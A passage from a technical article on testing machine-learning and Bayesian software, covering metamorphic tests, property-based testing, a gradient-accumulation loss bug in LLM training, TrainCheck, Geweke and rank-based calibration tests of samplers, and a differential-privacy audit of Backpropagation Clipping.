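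Some of the mutants that the tests caught have this symmetry too. One subtracted the penalty on large weights from the loss instead of adding it. The penalty doesn't depend on a weight's position, so the change gives no image orientation an advantage. But the losses for different orientations had a standard deviation of 18.1, probably because rewarding large weights makes training unstable. A correct program with unstable training could fail the test in the same way.

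### A forecaster already in use

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, tested a program that predicts computer outages from measurements such as memory use. The program chooses inputs that correlate strongly with the quantity to forecast, then forecasts it with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The researchers wrote 19 metamorphic relations, 10 for the correlation step and 9 for the LSTM.

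The forecaster rescales its data to run from 0 to 1, using (x − min)/(max − min), and converts its forecasts back. Adding 309 to every value also adds 309 to the minimum and maximum, so the network trains on the same numbers and the forecast should rise by 309. Another test adds a large constant to the validation data only, then subtracts it from the forecast. The minimum and maximum should come from the training data, so the result should still differ substantially from the original forecast. If the two are identical, the program has wrongly taken the minimum and maximum from the validation data. A third group of tests checks how the program handles short files. If the network reads 10 days to forecast 2, the program should train on a file of 12 days and refuse a file of 11.

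One of the 19 relations is wrong. It requires a correlation to stay the same when the tester multiplies one feature by any nonzero constant, but a negative constant reverses the correlation's sign. Another relation on the list correctly requires a correlation of −1 between a feature and its negative. Correct code would fail the faulty test whenever the constant was negative and the correlation was not zero.

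Testing the program revealed eight issues that the usual checks on validation data had missed, though some may not be implementation errors. One of the relations that failed requires a feature to have a correlation of exactly 1 with a copy of itself, which follows from the formula for a correlation. Others require the program to discard outliers, which the formula includes, or require that no tiny change to the input can double the forecast, which the LSTM algorithm does not guarantee. Failures of these other relations may point to a poor specification or a poor trained model.

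#### Allowing for random training

To allow for randomness, the researchers wrote a similar forecaster for sales data and trained it ten times without changing anything. Its forecasts for the same input averaged 72.5, with a standard deviation of 14.7. They divided this by √10 to get a standard error of 4.6 and proposed taking any later result outside 72.5 ± 1.96 × 4.6 (63.4 to 81.6) as indicating a bug with 95% confidence. But this interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and the forecast from a single run varies much more. Two of the ten original forecasts, 33.3 and 83.2, fall outside it. If the forecasts were normally distributed, correct code would fail such a test about 54% of the time. They recommend 30 runs, which would narrow the interval and raise the false alarm rate to about 72%.

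For one new run, the correct 95% interval would be roughly 38 to 107, again assuming a normal distribution. A test with those limits would catch an error of 20 in the forecast only about 16% of the time. As with any noisy score, averaging over many runs of each version would make the test more powerful.

Dwarakanath and colleagues also planted errors in their own forecaster, using a mutation tool that produced 403 mutants. They removed those that crashed or changed only printed messages or settings, which left 44. The relations caught 29 of these (66%). If the tests used the narrow interval, some of the 29 may be false alarms.

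The 15 missed mutants were probably in parts of the program that none of the relations could reach, though the paper doesn't discuss what they had in common. The relations that caught the other mutants all tested rescaling or how the program cuts the data into sequences. For example, when a tester adds 309 to all the data, the network still receives the same numbers, so any error in the network, its loss or its updates affects both runs equally. Only an error in the conversion to or from the 0 to 1 scale can break that relation.

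Comparing a single training step avoids much of the noise. Wen and colleagues calculate the relative difference between a gradient g and a reference gradient,

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

and measure how large s becomes without any error. They take the larger of two values: the difference between two runs of the same code, and the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the reference. A check fails if s exceeds four times this noise level. In tests of three models on three training frameworks, runs without a known defect stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, and the steps that failed because of a known defect reached at least 4.35 times. The margin is narrow, but the threshold at least comes from measured noise. *TTrace* (2025) describes another system that compares intermediate values with those of a reference program.

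### Generated inputs

The tests so far use existing data, but a property-based testing tool, such as Hypothesis for Python, generates its own. The programmer describes the allowed inputs and the property to check, and the tool tries perhaps a hundred random inputs, weighted toward awkward ones such as zeros, repeated values and very large numbers.

Suppose a function standardises a list of numbers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and the stated property is that every output is finite. If the tool generates a list of eleven copies of 48,213, the standard deviation is 0, so the function divides by zero and the property fails.

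The tool then shrinks the input by looking for a simpler one that still fails. It deletes some of the numbers and reruns the test. If the test still fails, it keeps the shorter list. Otherwise, it restores the numbers and tries a different deletion. It simplifies the values in the same way, replacing 48,213 with smaller numbers. When it can't find a simpler input that fails, it reports the last one that did, which here would be the list [0]. The cause is much easier to see in that list than in the original.

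If randomness in the code makes the same input sometimes pass and sometimes fail, this search may discard a useful simplification or keep an irrelevant one. The test should therefore fix the seed or include it among the generated inputs. False alarms also accumulate across inputs. A statistical check with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per input would fail at least once in about 10% of runs over 100 independent inputs. Exact relations avoid this problem, and the tool can generate data for them, such as random training sets and random reorderings of those sets.

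Herbold and Haar (2020), in *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, tested one of the weakest possible properties, that training and prediction do not crash on valid data. They designed the data distributions by hand, so there was no automatic shrinking. They wrote 22 tests for classifiers and 15 for clustering algorithms, which group unlabelled data. Running these on 72 algorithms from the established libraries Weka, scikit-learn and Spark MLlib, they found 11 previously unknown bugs.

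Eight of these appeared when the features ranged from 0 to 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸, close to the largest number the standard 64-bit format can hold. Adding or squaring such values can give infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives an undefined result. In Weka, a bad numerical comparison made seven tree-building algorithms recurse until they ran out of memory. The other three bugs came from more ordinary data. One classifier in scikit-learn could crash when every feature was zero, and two others could crash when all the examples belonged to the same class. A network-based classifier in Weka could crash when every example had its own category.

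Tests that used only the default settings would have missed six of the 11 bugs. Trying every combination of settings would be impractical, since a single decision tree algorithm in Weka has 2,304. Herbold and Haar changed one setting at a time within three groups of compatible settings, which reduced the number to 28. The full test suite took 93 hours, but one test with 10,000 categories per feature took 79 of those hours and found no bugs. Most of the others finished in under a second.

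Whether a crash on values near 10³⁰⁸ is an implementation error depends on whether the specification covers such data. Spark's developers decided not to fix the bug in their library, while scikit-learn's had fixed three of theirs by the time Herbold and Haar wrote. Crash tests also don't check whether the output is accurate. On ordinary data, every mutant in the two studies by Dwarakanath and colleagues would pass them, because the researchers had discarded any that crashed.

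### Batch size and the loss of a language model

Metamorphic tests also work on language models. For example, altering a model's reasoning text can show whether a grader takes it into account. Another test applies to gradient accumulation. When a batch, the set of texts used for one update, is too large to fit in memory, programs often split it into part-batches, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end. According to *Gradient accumulation*, in Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, the update should be the same as for the whole batch. If a tester splits the same batch differently, the loss and the gradient should therefore stay the same, apart from rounding.

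In *Bugs in LLM Training* (October 2024), Daniel and Michael tested whether splitting a batch changes the loss in Unsloth, their own training software. They kept the batch at 16 texts and split it into part-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 texts. The loss rose with the number of part-batches. A researcher had reported the same discrepancy in 2021, and another had just rediscovered it.

The error was in the averaging. The loss of a batch should be the total loss of all its tokens, which are words or word fragments, divided by the number of tokens. The faulty programs calculated the mean loss of each part-batch and then averaged the means. Suppose one part-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 3, and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1:

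- correct loss: (10 × 3 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.2
- faulty loss: (3 + 1)/2 = 2.0

Each token in the short part-batch has five times its proper weight, and each token in the long one has a little over half its proper weight. The gradient contains the same error, so the model learns too much from short texts.

The loss can also come out too low. If the short part-batch had a mean loss of 1 and the long one a mean loss of 3, the correct figure would be 2.8, and the faulty program would still report 2.0. If m is the number of tokens in a part-batch and ℓ its mean loss, the difference is

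faulty − correct = −Cov(m, ℓ)/m̄

where the covariance is taken across the part-batches and m̄ is their average number of tokens. Daniel and Michael prove that the faulty loss is always higher, but their proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, which gives short texts a higher mean. The formula also shows how a test could miss the error. If all the part-batches have the same number of tokens, the difference is zero. If their lengths differ but their mean losses happen to agree, the loss is right and the gradient can still be wrong. A good test therefore uses texts of very different lengths and compares gradients.

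Two experiments contradicted the popular explanation that rounding caused the discrepancy. People could mistake a real error for rounding noise because the relation holds only approximately on a real computer. Researchers found the same gap when they accumulated the gradients in more precise 32-bit arithmetic. Daniel and Michael then removed the division by the number of tokens, and the loss curves for all the splits coincided. They also measured the length of the vector of differences between the trained weights. Rounding accounted for about 0.0068, while the faulty runs differed from whole-batch training by 0.0196 to 0.0286.

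In the Transformers library, muellerzr (2024) proposed a fix that loads all the part-batches for an update in advance, counts their items and passes the total to the loss function. A custom loss function has to use this total, or the library divides the loss by the number of part-batches, as before.

The new count was later found to be wrong too. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a text of 10 tokens contains only 9 predictions. The library was also counting positions without a prediction, until a later change corrected this (*Fix num_items_in_batch over-counting for causal LM losses*). For a batch of 10-token texts, dividing by 10 instead of 9 makes the loss and the gradient 10% too small. An independent calculation of the loss would have revealed this error, but changing the split would not, because the total is the same wrong number for every split. Wen and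 colleagues recompute the loss from the model's outputs, and each time they also plant an error in a copy of the data to confirm that their check can detect one.

### Inferring relations from healthy runs

Someone has to think of each of these relations. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from correct training runs and then checks them while another program trains. The paper's main example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that researchers trained on 384 graphics processors in 2022. The software split most layers across processors but kept a full copy of certain small layers on each. A bug made it limit the size of these layers' gradients on only one processor, so the copies diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for 10 days.

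Checking that copies of the same weights are equal would have exposed the bug. The copies should match exactly even though training is random, because each should receive the same update whatever the random draws. Jiang and colleagues had expected to need statistical rules, but found that many errors break exact rules when the check is applied to individual operations instead of the loss or accuracy.

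To infer such rules, TrainCheck records which functions a healthy program calls and how the weights change. It has five templates for rules, such as "these two values are equal" or "this function must run before that one". It fills them in with everything it finds in the recordings, then looks for a condition that separates the cases where each candidate rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds no such condition, it drops the rule. Equality between weights, for example, fails in most cases because most layers are split. In one recording it held once for every 38 times it failed. A tool that kept only rules with a high success rate would discard it, but TrainCheck finds that equality holds whenever the software has marked a layer as not split. A run on two processors was enough to infer this rule.

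Recording every weight would take too much time and space, so TrainCheck stores a hash of each set of weights, a short code that is almost certain to change if any number changes. It can detect a difference of 0.00000001 between two copies but can't measure how large a difference is. It also can't detect a wrong value that is the same on every processor.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real-world errors. It detected 18, each within one training step of the faulty code's first effect. Tools that monitored for unusual losses, accuracies or gradient sizes detected 2 between them. Of the two errors TrainCheck missed, one stopped training too early because of a wrong step count, and the other affected only the saved copy of the model. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs. It typically slowed training by less than 2% on realistic workloads.

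This is better evidence than a catch rate for mutants, which may not resemble real errors. Jiang and colleagues also studied 88 silent errors with known causes and found only 32% of them in the user's own code. Another 32% were in the training framework, 12% in mathematical operations, 12% in hardware and 8% in compilers. The mutants of Dwarakanath and colleagues were changes to single lines in the application's own files, so at best they represent errors in the user's code. The 20 real errors are not a random sample either. Jiang and colleagues could only use errors that someone had already diagnosed and that they could reproduce, and 6 of the 20 came from the study they had used to design the templates.

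Some inferred rules describe only how the example programs happened to behave. On 63 healthy programs, the false positive rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had five or six examples. But six examples can produce about 3,000 rules, so even a small percentage could mean dozens of false alarms. Jiang and colleagues reduced the set to 100, because checking every rule would be impractical and some rules were redundant or unimportant. In one investigation of a real bug, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. Several of these came from a rule that a certain setting must equal 0.5, inferred because it did in the example. The other 52 were enough to locate the fault. The optimiser, which updates the weights, held the wrong set of parameters.

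The choice of examples also determines which errors TrainCheck can find. It detected an average of 91% of the 18 errors when given two recordings of the same program under other settings, and 76% when given five general tutorials. One error involved a feature that only 1 of 15 available tutorials used. Errors in a shared library are harder to find because the examples may contain them too. Before October 2024, any example that accumulated gradients with the faulty averaging would have looked correct, so TrainCheck could not have learned from it that the averaging was wrong.

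## Checking Bayesian samplers against a known distribution

A Bayesian sampler is easier to test than most learning code because probability theory determines the distribution its random draws must follow, even though nobody can predict any single draw. A tester can compare the draws with that distribution instead of with an example run that worked correctly.

Bayesian statistics describes an unknown quantity μ with probabilities. The prior p(μ) states how plausible each value is before any data arrive, and the posterior p(μ | y) states how plausible it is given data y. Bayes' rule connects them:

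p(μ | y) = p(μ) p(y | μ) / p(y)

Here p(y | μ) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if μ is the true value. The denominator is a sum or integral over every possible μ, which is usually too hard to compute when there are many unknowns. Programs therefore draw samples from the posterior, often with a Markov chain, which moves at random from one value to the next. The rule for moving ensures that, in the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A Gibbs sampler, for example, redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed.

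Suppose μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement y equals μ plus normal noise of variance 1. The posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so its standard deviation is 0.71. Random number functions often take a standard deviation, and if the programmer passes the variance instead, the draws have the correct mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. In this model a tester could compare the draws with the formula directly. Realistic models rarely have such a formula, but the two main tests of samplers don't need one.

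### Geweke's joint distribution test

Geweke's *Getting it right* (2004) exploits the fact that a Bayesian model defines a joint distribution of parameters and data, which a program can simulate in two ways:

1. Draw μ from the prior, then draw y given μ. Repeat from scratch, so that every pair is independent.
2. Start from one such pair. Use the sampler under test to draw a new μ given the current y, then draw a new y given the new μ. Repeat both steps many times.

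If the sampler is correct, both simulators produce pairs from the same distribution. The tester picks some functions of the pair, such as μ and μ². For each function, the tester computes its average under each simulator and divides the difference between the two averages by the standard error of that difference.

In the example, the average of μ is 0 for both simulators, so that comparison misses the error. The average of μ² reveals it. If V is the long-run variance of μ in the second simulator and s is the standard deviation that the sampler uses, then

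V = (V + 1)/4 + s²

because each new μ is half of y plus noise, and y has variance V + 1. With the correct s² of 0.5, V is 1, which matches the prior. With the faulty s² of 0.25, V is 0.67.

Some of that gap builds up over repeated steps. A single faulty step from correct data gives a variance of 0.75, but the narrower values of μ then produce narrower data, which narrow μ further. In *Testing MCMC code*, Grosse and Duvenaud (2014) show how strong this effect can be. In their program, which sorts data into clusters, they deliberately wrote 0.51 instead of 0.5 in the formula for the variance within a cluster. In ordinary use, this error would make the variance about 2% too large, which might go unnoticed. In Geweke's test, the program generates new data with the inflated variance and then inflates it again, so the excess grows to about 4% and keeps growing until it is obvious.

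The second simulator's pairs are correlated, which makes the standard error hard to estimate. In the normal example, successive values of μ have a correlation of 0.5 with one measurement. With 100 measurements, the data determine μ so tightly that the correlation is 0.99, and 201 rounds provide only as much information about the average as one independent draw. Grosse and Duvenaud therefore recommend testing with few data points. Gandy and Scott (2020), in *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods*, applied Geweke's test to two correct samplers for a highly correlated model. With a nominal false alarm rate of 1% and a limited number of draws, the test rejected them 52% and 44% of the time.

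### Ranks instead of averages

Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, proposed a test that leaves the sampler unaltered. Geweke's test has to insert a step that redraws the data, which is impossible in some packaged software. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, corrected a flaw in the 2006 version and gave the test the form that statisticians now use:

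1. Draw a true value of μ from the prior.
2. Simulate data y given that value.
3. Run the sampler on y to get L draws.
4. Count how many draws are below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat the procedure N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If everything is correct and the draws are independent, each of the L + 1 ranks is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, drawing μ from the prior and then y from the model gives the same joint distribution as drawing y first and then μ from the posterior. Given the data, the true value is therefore one more draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to land in any position when all L + 1 values are sorted.

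One simulated data set can't replace this procedure. As *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, a correct 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, and Bayesian intervals have the right coverage only on average over the prior, not for each particular value.

In the normal example, the faulty draws are too tightly bunched around y/2. The true value falls outside the bunch too often, so very low and very high ranks are too common and the histogram is U-shaped. In 200 simulations, about 73 ranks would fall in the lowest or highest tenth, compared with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5.7 for a correct sampler.

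The same mistake produces a different shape if the variances are above 1, because squaring a number above 1 increases it. The table applies when there are many draws per data set and the prior and the noise have the same variance.

| Variance of prior and of noise | Correct standard deviation | Faulty standard deviation | Ranks in each outer tenth | Ranks in each of the two middle tenths | Shape |
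|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 18.2% | 7.1% | ∪ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | flat |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.5% | 19.4% | ∩ |

When both variances are 2, the posterior variance and its square root are both 1, so no test of the output can find the error. Cook and colleagues warn against round test settings because code that uses s² instead of s looks correct when s is 1. They planted a similar error in a model of grouped data by writing 5 where the formula required 5². Twenty simulated data sets were enough to find it, with a p-value of 0.002 after correction for multiple tests, and the most extreme results pointed to the faulty parameter.

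If the draws are generally too low, the true value ranks too high and the histogram slopes upwards. A ∪-shaped histogram can also mean that the code's prior is too narrow. Talts and colleagues produced one by drawing true values with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1.

The 2006 version divided each rank by L to get a quantile, then converted the quantile to a z-score. *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), a blog post by one of the rank test's developers, explains that the theory behind this holds only for exactly computed quantiles of continuous distributions. A quantile calculated from L draws can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes the z-score infinite. With 100 independent draws and 20 data sets, a third of all tests of a correct sampler would produce at least one infinite z-score. Cook and colleagues used 5,000 draws, which makes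 this rare. Counting ranks avoids the problem for any L.

### A sampler that ignores the data

Suppose an indexing error stops the data from reaching the sampler, which then returns draws from the prior. Its answers are useless, but it passes the rank test because the true value and the draws both come from the prior, which makes every rank equally likely. Cook and colleagues acknowledged that neither their test nor Geweke's would detect this error.

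In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show that the failure comes from the choice of what to rank. Among draws from the prior, the true μ usually ranks high when y is high and low when y is low, and these deviations cancel over all data sets. To fix this, they rank a test quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters, and they recommend the likelihood p(y | μ) as a default.

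The tester calculates the likelihood of the observed y under the true μ and under each draw, then counts how many draws have a lower likelihood than the true value. A correct sampler still gives uniform ranks, because the true value is one more draw from the posterior. In the normal example, if the sampler returns the prior, the true μ has a higher likelihood than a draw in 70% of comparisons instead of 50%, and after 20 simulations the average rank would typically be about three standard errors too high. In a model with two unknowns and three data points, Modrák and colleagues found large discrepancies after a handful of simulations.

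They also prove that any wrong posterior can be detected using a data-dependent quantity, the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density the program samples from. Nobody can normally calculate this ratio, since it requires the correct posterior density. But for a sampler that draws from the prior, Bayes' rule reduces it to p(y | μ)/p(y). The denominator is the same for every draw on a given data set, so ranking by the likelihood gives the same order as ranking by the ratio.

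Geweke's test can also find this error if the program saves each new μ with the y that the sampler has just received. When the sampler ignores the data, the two are independent, so in the normal example the average of (y − μ)² would be 3 instead of 1. The test misses the error if the program instead saves μ with the y generated from it, because that pair has the correct distribution even when the sampler ignores the data.

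#### Errors that the likelihood exposes, and some it misses

The likelihood also helps with samplers that do use the data. Gandy and Scott tested a Gibbs sampler for a model in which y is the sum of two unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂, plus noise. Each unknown has a prior standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. The data determine the sum precisely but constrain each unknown only weakly. In one faulty version, the variance formula used standard deviations instead of variances, which made each step's variance about three times too large. The error hardly changes the spread of θ₁, but it greatly changes the distance between θ₁ + θ₂ and y.

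The rank tests used several test quantities, each at a false alarm rate of 1%. The test on θ₁ detected the error in 15% of trials, and the test on the likelihood detected it in all 10,000. A second faulty sampler cut off one side of each distribution at its mean, choosing the side at random. The likelihood test rejected this sampler in only 1% of trials, which is the false alarm rate, while the test on the product θ₁θ₂ rejected it in every trial.

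Modrák and colleagues describe another case from the user forum of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian modelling. The task was to sample a list of increasing positive numbers that add up to 1. The code needed a correction factor for the change of variables, and one derivation of it used the exponent K − 1 instead of K. The results were only slightly biased, so an informal check would probably have missed the error. Ranking the smallest number in the list, or the prior density, exposed it fairly quickly. Ranking the likelihood took longer because the error was in the prior. The test passed after they corrected the exponent.

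Small omissions are harder to find. When a sampler ignored one of three data points, checking the likelihood revealed the problem reliably after about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy in the likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations, although checking the likelihood of the missing point alone exposed the error relatively quickly. A tester who suspects an off-by-one error in the data handling can add a check on the likelihood of a single point, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

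### Cost and correlated draws

The rank test requires fitting the model many times. Cook and colleagues ran it on 20 data sets in about a minute with a simple model and 2.5 hours with a complex one. Geweke's test requires only one long run, but it took about four minutes on the simple model because its draws were highly correlated. Talts and colleagues used 1,000 to 10,000 data sets, which took at most a few hours on computing clusters because the fits can run in parallel. Saving time by taking fewer draws per fit is difficult. Modrák and colleagues estimate that checking whether a chain has settled requires the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws.

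Correlation causes false alarms here too. Successive draws from a Markov chain cluster, so the true value is too often below or above all of them, and the histogram has spikes at both ends. Talts and colleagues thin the chain. For example, if ten correlated draws carry as much information as one independent draw, they keep every tenth draw. Thinning works if the tester can estimate the correlation. In one of Gandy and Scott's experiments, the estimate came from only 100 steps of a slow chain, and the test rejected the correct sampler every time.

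Gandy and Scott's own rank test needs no such estimate. The true value is already a draw from the posterior, so the chain can start there without a warm-up. They assign it a random position in a sequence of L values, then run the chain from it twice, once to fill the later positions and once to fill the earlier ones. If the sampler is correct, the true value's rank is exactly uniform, however correlated the draws are. The method requires a reversible chain, one that, in the long run, moves from a to b as often as from b to a. A Gibbs sampler that updates its unknowns in a fixed order isn't reversible, and the test rejected a correct sampler of that kind 77% of the time.

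For automated builds, they repeat the test only when the result is ambiguous. With the default settings, the test fails at once if the p-value is below about 0.0000014 and passes if it is above about 0.15. Otherwise, it runs again with four times as many simulations, for up to seven rounds. The overall false alarm rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and when the code is correct, the extra rounds add about 69% to the expected computation.

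### What a failure can mean

A failed test shows that the simulator, the model code and the sampling algorithm are inconsistent, but any of them could be at fault. The algorithm can fail even if the code follows it exactly. Talts and colleagues ran Stan on a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools and got clearly non-uniform ranks. The code was correct, but the posterior had a narrow region that the chain rarely entered. When they rewrote the model in an equivalent form that was easier to explore, the ranks became uniform.

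In other cases, the published algorithm was wrong. In his original paper, Geweke found and corrected errors in two earlier articles. Gandy and Scott tested a 1999 method for finding the number of waves in a noisy signal. Its formula for accepting an extra wave lacked a factor of k + 1, where k is the current number of waves, so the sampler favoured too few. At least nine later papers used the same formula before other researchers proved it wrong in 2013. The sampler failed the rank test with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ and passed after the correction. *A note on simulation methods for the Dirichlet-Laplace prior* (2025) used a variant of Geweke's test to show that a published sampler for a regression model was wrong.

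*An MCMC hypothesis test to check a claimed sampler* (2025) describes a test that rejected a method published in 1999 for generating random matrices. Either the algorithm or the code could have been at fault, but two implementations gave similarly small p-values, which made a coding error unlikely. A program that implements the 1999 formula correctly still doesn't sample from the stated posterior.

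Exact checks on components help to locate a fault. For a Gibbs sampler, Grosse and Duvenaud compare each conditional distribution with the joint one. For any two values x and x′ of one unknown, and any values z of everything else,

p(x′ | z)/p(x | z) = p(x′, z)/p(x, z)

The two sides must agree apart from rounding, so the test can use random inputs and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ with practically no false alarms. When Grosse and Duvenaud planted the 0.51, only the test for the affected function failed. However, the test checks only probability formulas, not the code that draws samples. In the normal example, a programmer could write the posterior density correctly and still pass the variance to a random number function that expects the standard deviation. Grosse and Duvenaud therefore also compare the mean and variance of many samples with their exact values. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood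 using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) recommends running Geweke's test only after all the component tests pass.

Both whole-sampler tests are used today. The *Simulation-Based Calibration* chapter of Stan's manual covers the rank test. greta, an R package for Bayesian modelling, includes Geweke tests of its samplers that run only for releases. *Geometric ergodicity of the block Gibbs sampler for Bayesian linear mixed models* (2026) reports 84 comparisons from Geweke's test. Two differed by more than two standard errors, and chance alone would produce about four. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which models the decisions of language models, used 999 simulations and found uniform ranks for each parameter. It acknowledges that these ranks could miss an error in how the parameters vary together.

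### Training runs and their components

Neural network training seldom allows a test like this. A sampler's specification names a target distribution, which the tester can also simulate from in a second, simpler way, whereas the specification of gradient descent lists steps to follow. The final weights have a distribution across seeds, but usually no formula describes it, and the only way to sample from it is to run the training program.

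One exception is a network trained to produce posteriors. *Is cosmic birefringence due to dark energy or dark matter?* (2026) trained one to infer three physical parameters, took 1,000 draws for each simulated data set and found no significant deviation from uniform ranks. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapt the test to check accuracy for data like those observed, instead of across the whole prior, and apply it to a similar network. Both tests assess the trained model, so a failure could come from too little training or too small a network as well as from an error in the training code.

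Many components of ordinary training have a known distribution or average. Initial weights should have the specified variance, and a gradient estimator should have the right expected value. Dropout with a rate of 10% should switch off a tenth of the units on average and, in the usual version, divide the rest by 0.9 to keep the average output the same. A shuffling routine should produce every order equally often. A common mistake is to swap each item in turn with the item at a random position anywhere in the list. For three items, this gives 27 equally likely sequences of swaps, which can't be divided evenly among the six possible orders, so three orders have a probability of 5/27 and the other three 4/27. This bias would almost certainly go unnoticed in a training run. But in 10,000 shuffles of three items, each order should appear about 1,667 times, and the faulty routine's counts would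 average 1,852 or 1,481, about five standard deviations away.

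## An audit of a private training algorithm

Some training algorithms have a guaranteed limit on how far the distribution of their final weights can shift when the data change. The best-known guarantee of this kind is differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can depend on any one person's record. A tester can check this limit on complete training runs without knowing the distribution.

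### A promise about probabilities

Let M be a training algorithm that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ by one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

S could be, for example, all the models that recognise a certain photograph. If ε is 0.21, then e^ε is 1.23, so an outcome that has a 10% chance without someone's record can have at most about a 12.3% chance with it. The small δ, often 0.00001, allows for rare exceptions. If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no effect. An ε of 8 allows the probability to grow by a factor of almost 3,000.

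### Clipping and noise

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) describes the usual way to train a network with this guarantee, which is now called DP-SGD. For each example in a batch B, the program computes a separate gradient gᵢ and clips it, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise z and updates the weights. In the version that *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives, the steps are

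ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

θ ← θ − (α/|B|) · (Σ ḡᵢ + z), with z ~ N(0, σ²C²I)

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. This maximum change is called the sensitivity, and the noise must be proportional to it to mask any one example. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that clipping must come before averaging. Many programs clip the average instead, to keep training stable, but this doesn't limit how much one example contributes to it.

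Suppose a programmer makes the noise 100 times too small. The loss still falls, and accuracy probably improves, because the noise hinders learning. A minimum-accuracy test is then easier to pass than with correct code, and a researcher who chose between the two versions by accuracy would keep the faulty one. A unit test of the noise generator would also pass if the generator works but receives the wrong sensitivity.

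### The planted digit

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a system with an error of this kind. It clips the signals inside the network that are used to compute the gradients. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. This appeared to beat the previous best result by a factor of 30.

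To test the claim, Tramèr and colleagues needed an example whose presence in the training data they could detect from the model. They took an image from MNIST's test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. A network will seldom predict the wrong label unless it has trained on this example, so a low loss on the example suggests that it was in the training data.

They chose the image by trying 25 candidates with 1,000 models each, then trained 2,000 more models and used them to set a loss threshold of 2.64. They discarded all of these models because they had picked the image and threshold that gave the largest apparent ε, which could have been partly luck. They then trained 100,000 new models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus the planted image. The loss on the planted image was below 2.64 for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained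 without it.

### From error rates to a bound on ε

Let S be the set of models whose loss on the planted image is below 2.64. The probability of S with the image in the data is the true positive rate (TPR) of the guess "this model trained on the image", and the probability without it is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition of differential privacy then gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

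The observed true and false positive rates, 4.922% and 0.174%, would give a lower bound on ε of 3.34, but these rates depend partly on chance. Even with very few models, a single true positive and no false positives would give an infinite bound. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used Clopper–Pearson limits, which come from the exact binomial distribution. These put the true positive rate above 4.491% and the false positive rate below 0.274%, so ε must be more than 2.79, over 13 times the claimed value. The chance of error in this conclusion is below 10⁻¹⁰.

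At this threshold, the guesses were right for only 52.4% of the models, below the 55% or so that a system with ε = 0.21 could allow. The evidence against the claim comes instead from the ratio of the two rates, so the audit used a threshold that few models passed.

A much smaller audit would have been enough. With 1,000 models on each side and the same underlying rates, one would expect about 49 true positives and 2 false positives. For 99% confidence overall, each limit can have a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The upper limit on the FPR is the rate at which 2 or fewer hits in 1,000 would have a probability of 0.5%, which is 0.924%. The lower limit on the TPR is the rate at which 49 or more hits would have that probability, which is 3.31%. The bound is

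ε ≥ ln((0.0331 − 0.00001)/0.00924) ≈ 1.28

This is still six times the claimed value.

### A factor of 4,096

The audit showed that the guarantee was false but not why, so Tramèr and colleagues had to search the code. The loss of a batch is an average, so each example's signal is already divided by |B| when it travels back through the network. The program clipped this reduced signal to the limit C, but calculated the sensitivity as if it had clipped the full signal, and so divided by |B| a second time. One example could change the gradient by C, but the program added only enough noise to hide a change of C/|B|. With a batch size of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted this analysis and began correcting the noise, which made the model significantly less accurate.

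Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They recommend a check that needs only one batch. If each example can contribute at most s, the gradient of the whole batch can't be longer than |B| · s. The original code violated this bound. Code that satisfies it could still be wrong, because contributions in different directions partly cancel, so the total can stay within the bound even if one contribution is too long.

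### Why passing an audit proves little

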